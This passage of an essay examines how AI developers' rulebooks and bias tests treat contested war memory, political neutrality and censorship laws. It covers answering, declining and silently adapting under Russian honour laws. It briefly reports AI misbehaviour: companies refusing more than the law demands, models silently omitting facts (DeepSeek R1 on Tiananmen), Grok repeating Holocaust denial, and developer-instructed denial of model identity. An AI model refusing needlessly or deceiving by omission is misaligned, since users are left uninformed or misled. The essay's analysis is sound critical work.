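In another example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved reply starts with "Absolutely!" and speaks of honouring history and the sacrifices behind people's freedoms. The rejected reply turns the holiday into an occasion for critical reflection and activism. OpenAI is right that someone who asks for reassurance about a family barbecue doesn't need a lecture. But if an American gets a plain yes, then by the symmetry test so should a Russian speaker in Tallinn who asks whether it is OK to lay flowers on 9 May, or a Croat who asks about 5 August, when Croatia celebrates the 1995 offensive from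 which some 200,000 Serbs fled. A model could add one sentence on how the neighbours feel if the user seems to want to know, but then it should do the same for an American who asks about Native Americans and the Fourth of July.

In a third example, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. Refusing is a violation. In the approved reply, the model first notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths through collectivisation, purges and camps, and then makes the case from industrialisation. This is a fair way to treat a pupil preparing for a debate, but the deaths appear only in the introduction, so a user who copies just the numbered points will have a tribute to Stalin that doesn't mention his victims. The point about industrialisation could include the famine caused by seizing grain to help fund it.

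Businesses can change the default too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model states that view as its own. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It forbids some deliberate deception in its usage policies, and it doesn't want outside customisation to bias ChatGPT itself. A history tutor built by a defence ministry would fall between these cases. Pupils would expect facts from it, and they couldn't tell from its answers that the ministry had ordered a point of view.

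OpenAI revised the document twice in the second half of 2026. The August edition "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which don't describe the new rule further. This matters for memorial texts because false premises usually arrive inside a request. A request for a poem about "the soldiers buried at Srebrenica", for example, assumes that the dead were soldiers. A good rule would have the model correct the premise before writing, since a note placed after the poem won't be carved on the memorial with it.

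The October edition is a larger rewrite. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the rules now rest on five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains the default. People can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This would rule out giving someone Moscow's account because they asked in Russian. The previous edition already said that facts should not change with the phrasing of a question.

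Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. This also applies to the older examples on history. Hardly anyone would defend a reply about Tiananmen that leaves out the massacre, whereas a speech for the Third Company at Varn requires choosing between two things that both matter. OpenAI also admits that its models don't fully follow the document yet, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

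### Other developers' rules and tests

Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to do the same, with little independent guidance on how to write one.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a detailed explanation of the company's intentions, and says that it is used in training and that the company's model, Claude, may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. The two companies' approaches lead to similar behaviour on divisive political questions, since the constitution also asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and mostly keep its own opinions to itself, though it says this does not excuse false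 balance. Anthropic's constitution is stricter on honesty. OpenAI lets a developer instruct the model to deny which model it is, whereas Anthropic rules out sincere lies even on instruction and wants Claude to tell users when there is something it can't help with, though not necessarily why.

Some companies also test for political bias, and Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods in late 2025. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same task from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and another model judged whether the two answers had the same depth and quality. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97, Grok 4 in 96, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. OpenAI asked about each of about 100 topics in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its models stayed close to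 objective on neutral questions and showed bias more often on emotionally charged ones.

All these models are now old, each company tested its own products, and most topics came from American politics. Grok scored nearly the highest in the same month that it repeated a Holocaust denier's claim about Auschwitz. This is a useful warning that a model's ability to write equally good essays for and against a tax is little evidence of its accuracy on the Holocaust.

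Paired prompts about war memory could reward the wrong behaviour if a tester built them carelessly. If the pair were "Explain why the Srebrenica killings were genocide" and "Explain why they were not", a model that answered both with equal conviction would get a perfect score and give half its users a false account. A better pair sets the same task for two events with similar evidence, such as a museum label on Polish villagers killed by the UPA and one on Ukrainian villagers killed by Polish units. The tester could then check whether both labels name the perpetrators, give the number of dead and use the word "massacre" where it applies.

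Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, would ask readers, rather than a model, whether an answer is neutral. His paper *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval". Under this standard, as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the share who say so should be the same on both sides. Stray rejects the simpler idea of training an AI to leave people's beliefs unchanged, because the AI would have to lie to anyone about to change their mind.

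His test would be useful for the Tallinn soldier. If 80 percent of Estonians but only 30 percent of Russian speakers felt fairly represented, the developer would know to check how the text treats Russian speakers' views. The test is riskier for a crime that one side denies. Suppose 90 percent of Tolmaris and 40 percent of Arvenians approve of an account of the killings at Lesk. A developer could close the gap by explaining better why Arvenians honour Ilvar, or by softening the description of the massacre until approval was 60 percent in both groups. Stray's wording helps a little here, since an Arvenian can agree that a text includes her perspective fairly while disliking its conclusion. But people don't always make that distinction, and writers should use equal approval only to choose among accounts that are already accurate.

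### Answering, declining or adapting under an honour law

Suppose a student in Perm asks a chatbot what Soviet soldiers did to civilians in Germany in 1945. In Russia, answering publicly could lead to a charge of insulting the defenders of the fatherland. The company that runs the chatbot can let it answer, have it decline openly, or adapt the answer without telling anyone.

An honest answer might read:

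> Soviet soldiers raped very large numbers of women in Germany in 1945, and killed and robbed many civilians. Estimates of the number raped range from hundreds of thousands to about two million, based on incomplete records. Commanders punished some soldiers but often failed to stop them. Many of the men had seen Soviet towns that German forces had destroyed, and about 27 million Soviet people died in the war. That helps explain their hatred but does not excuse the crimes. If you publish this in Russia, you could face prosecution.

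The case for answering is that the student asked a factual question that historians can answer, and a law against disrespect doesn't make the answer less true. A private reply also differs from a public post, and the last sentence lets the student decide what to do with the answer. A model that withheld the answer to protect the student would be making that decision for an adult.

The argument against giving such an answer is that it could harm the student, who may paste it into an essay without reading the warning. Since September 2025, Russians can be fined merely for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist content. Local employees are also at risk. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed a voting app made by supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute their staff in Russia. And if the government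 blocks the service, the student loses its help with everything else. These risks are serious, although a company can avoid some of them by not keeping staff or chat records in the country.

Declining openly means telling the student that the company will not answer and why. Google did something similar with its Chinese search engine from 2006 to 2010, telling users at the bottom of the page that it had removed some results because of local law. The student isn't given a false belief, knows that something is missing, and can look elsewhere, but most people won't. A refusal leaves them with whatever they learned at school, which in Russia means Medinsky's textbook. Companies also tend to refuse more than the law demands, because nobody fines them for an unnecessary refusal.

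If a model responds with "Let's talk about something else," the student can't tell whether it lacks the information, has malfunctioned or treats the question as offensive. A useful refusal would give the reason and tell the student that an answer exists: "Russian law restricts public statements about the conduct of Soviet soldiers, so this service does not answer questions about it. Historians have published detailed work on the subject."

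Silent adaptation would give the student a paragraph about the liberation of Berlin and soldiers who shared their bread with German children. The paragraph could be entirely accurate, since Soviet soldiers did feed civilians there. Defenders can argue that an incomplete history lesson is worth accepting for a service that also explains cancer drugs. They can also argue that newspapers in censored countries have always worked this way and that readers learn to notice what is missing, but the comparison is weak because readers of a Soviet newspaper knew who controlled it and could compare it with rumours and foreign radio. A chatbot built abroad appears to be independent of the Russian government, so the student would take the omission as evidence that there was nothing to tell.

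Silent adaptation can also reach users everywhere if a company trains it into the model instead of filtering answers in one country. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, people who ran it on their own computers outside China still got evasive answers about Tiananmen.

The options are therefore listed from best to worst. OpenAI has a similar ranking for confidential information, with a good answer first, a refusal second and a lie of omission last. The same reasoning applies here, because a person who is refused an answer still knows that they don't have it.

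OpenAI is less clear about what it would do under an honour law. It promises further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws, especially where human rights are involved. But it doesn't promise a notice in the answer itself, and it exempts legal compliance from the rule that local versions may not override its main principles. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 edition puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable laws, and he thinks this is a change for the worse. He is probably right about war memory, unless OpenAI says which laws count. A model that obeyed article 354.1 would have to break its own rules on omission.

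OpenAI has mostly avoided the problem in Russia and China by not offering ChatGPT there. Not operating in a country is a fourth option. It keeps a company's answers honest, but it leaves the student in Perm with Alice, the Russian assistant that censors its own answers.

A government may forbid both an answer and any notice that it has been withheld. A company that keeps operating under those terms could still remove history from its service entirely and keep offering help with mathematics, translation and medicine. The student would lose a lot, including honest help with the siege of Leningrad, but would at least see that history was unavailable.
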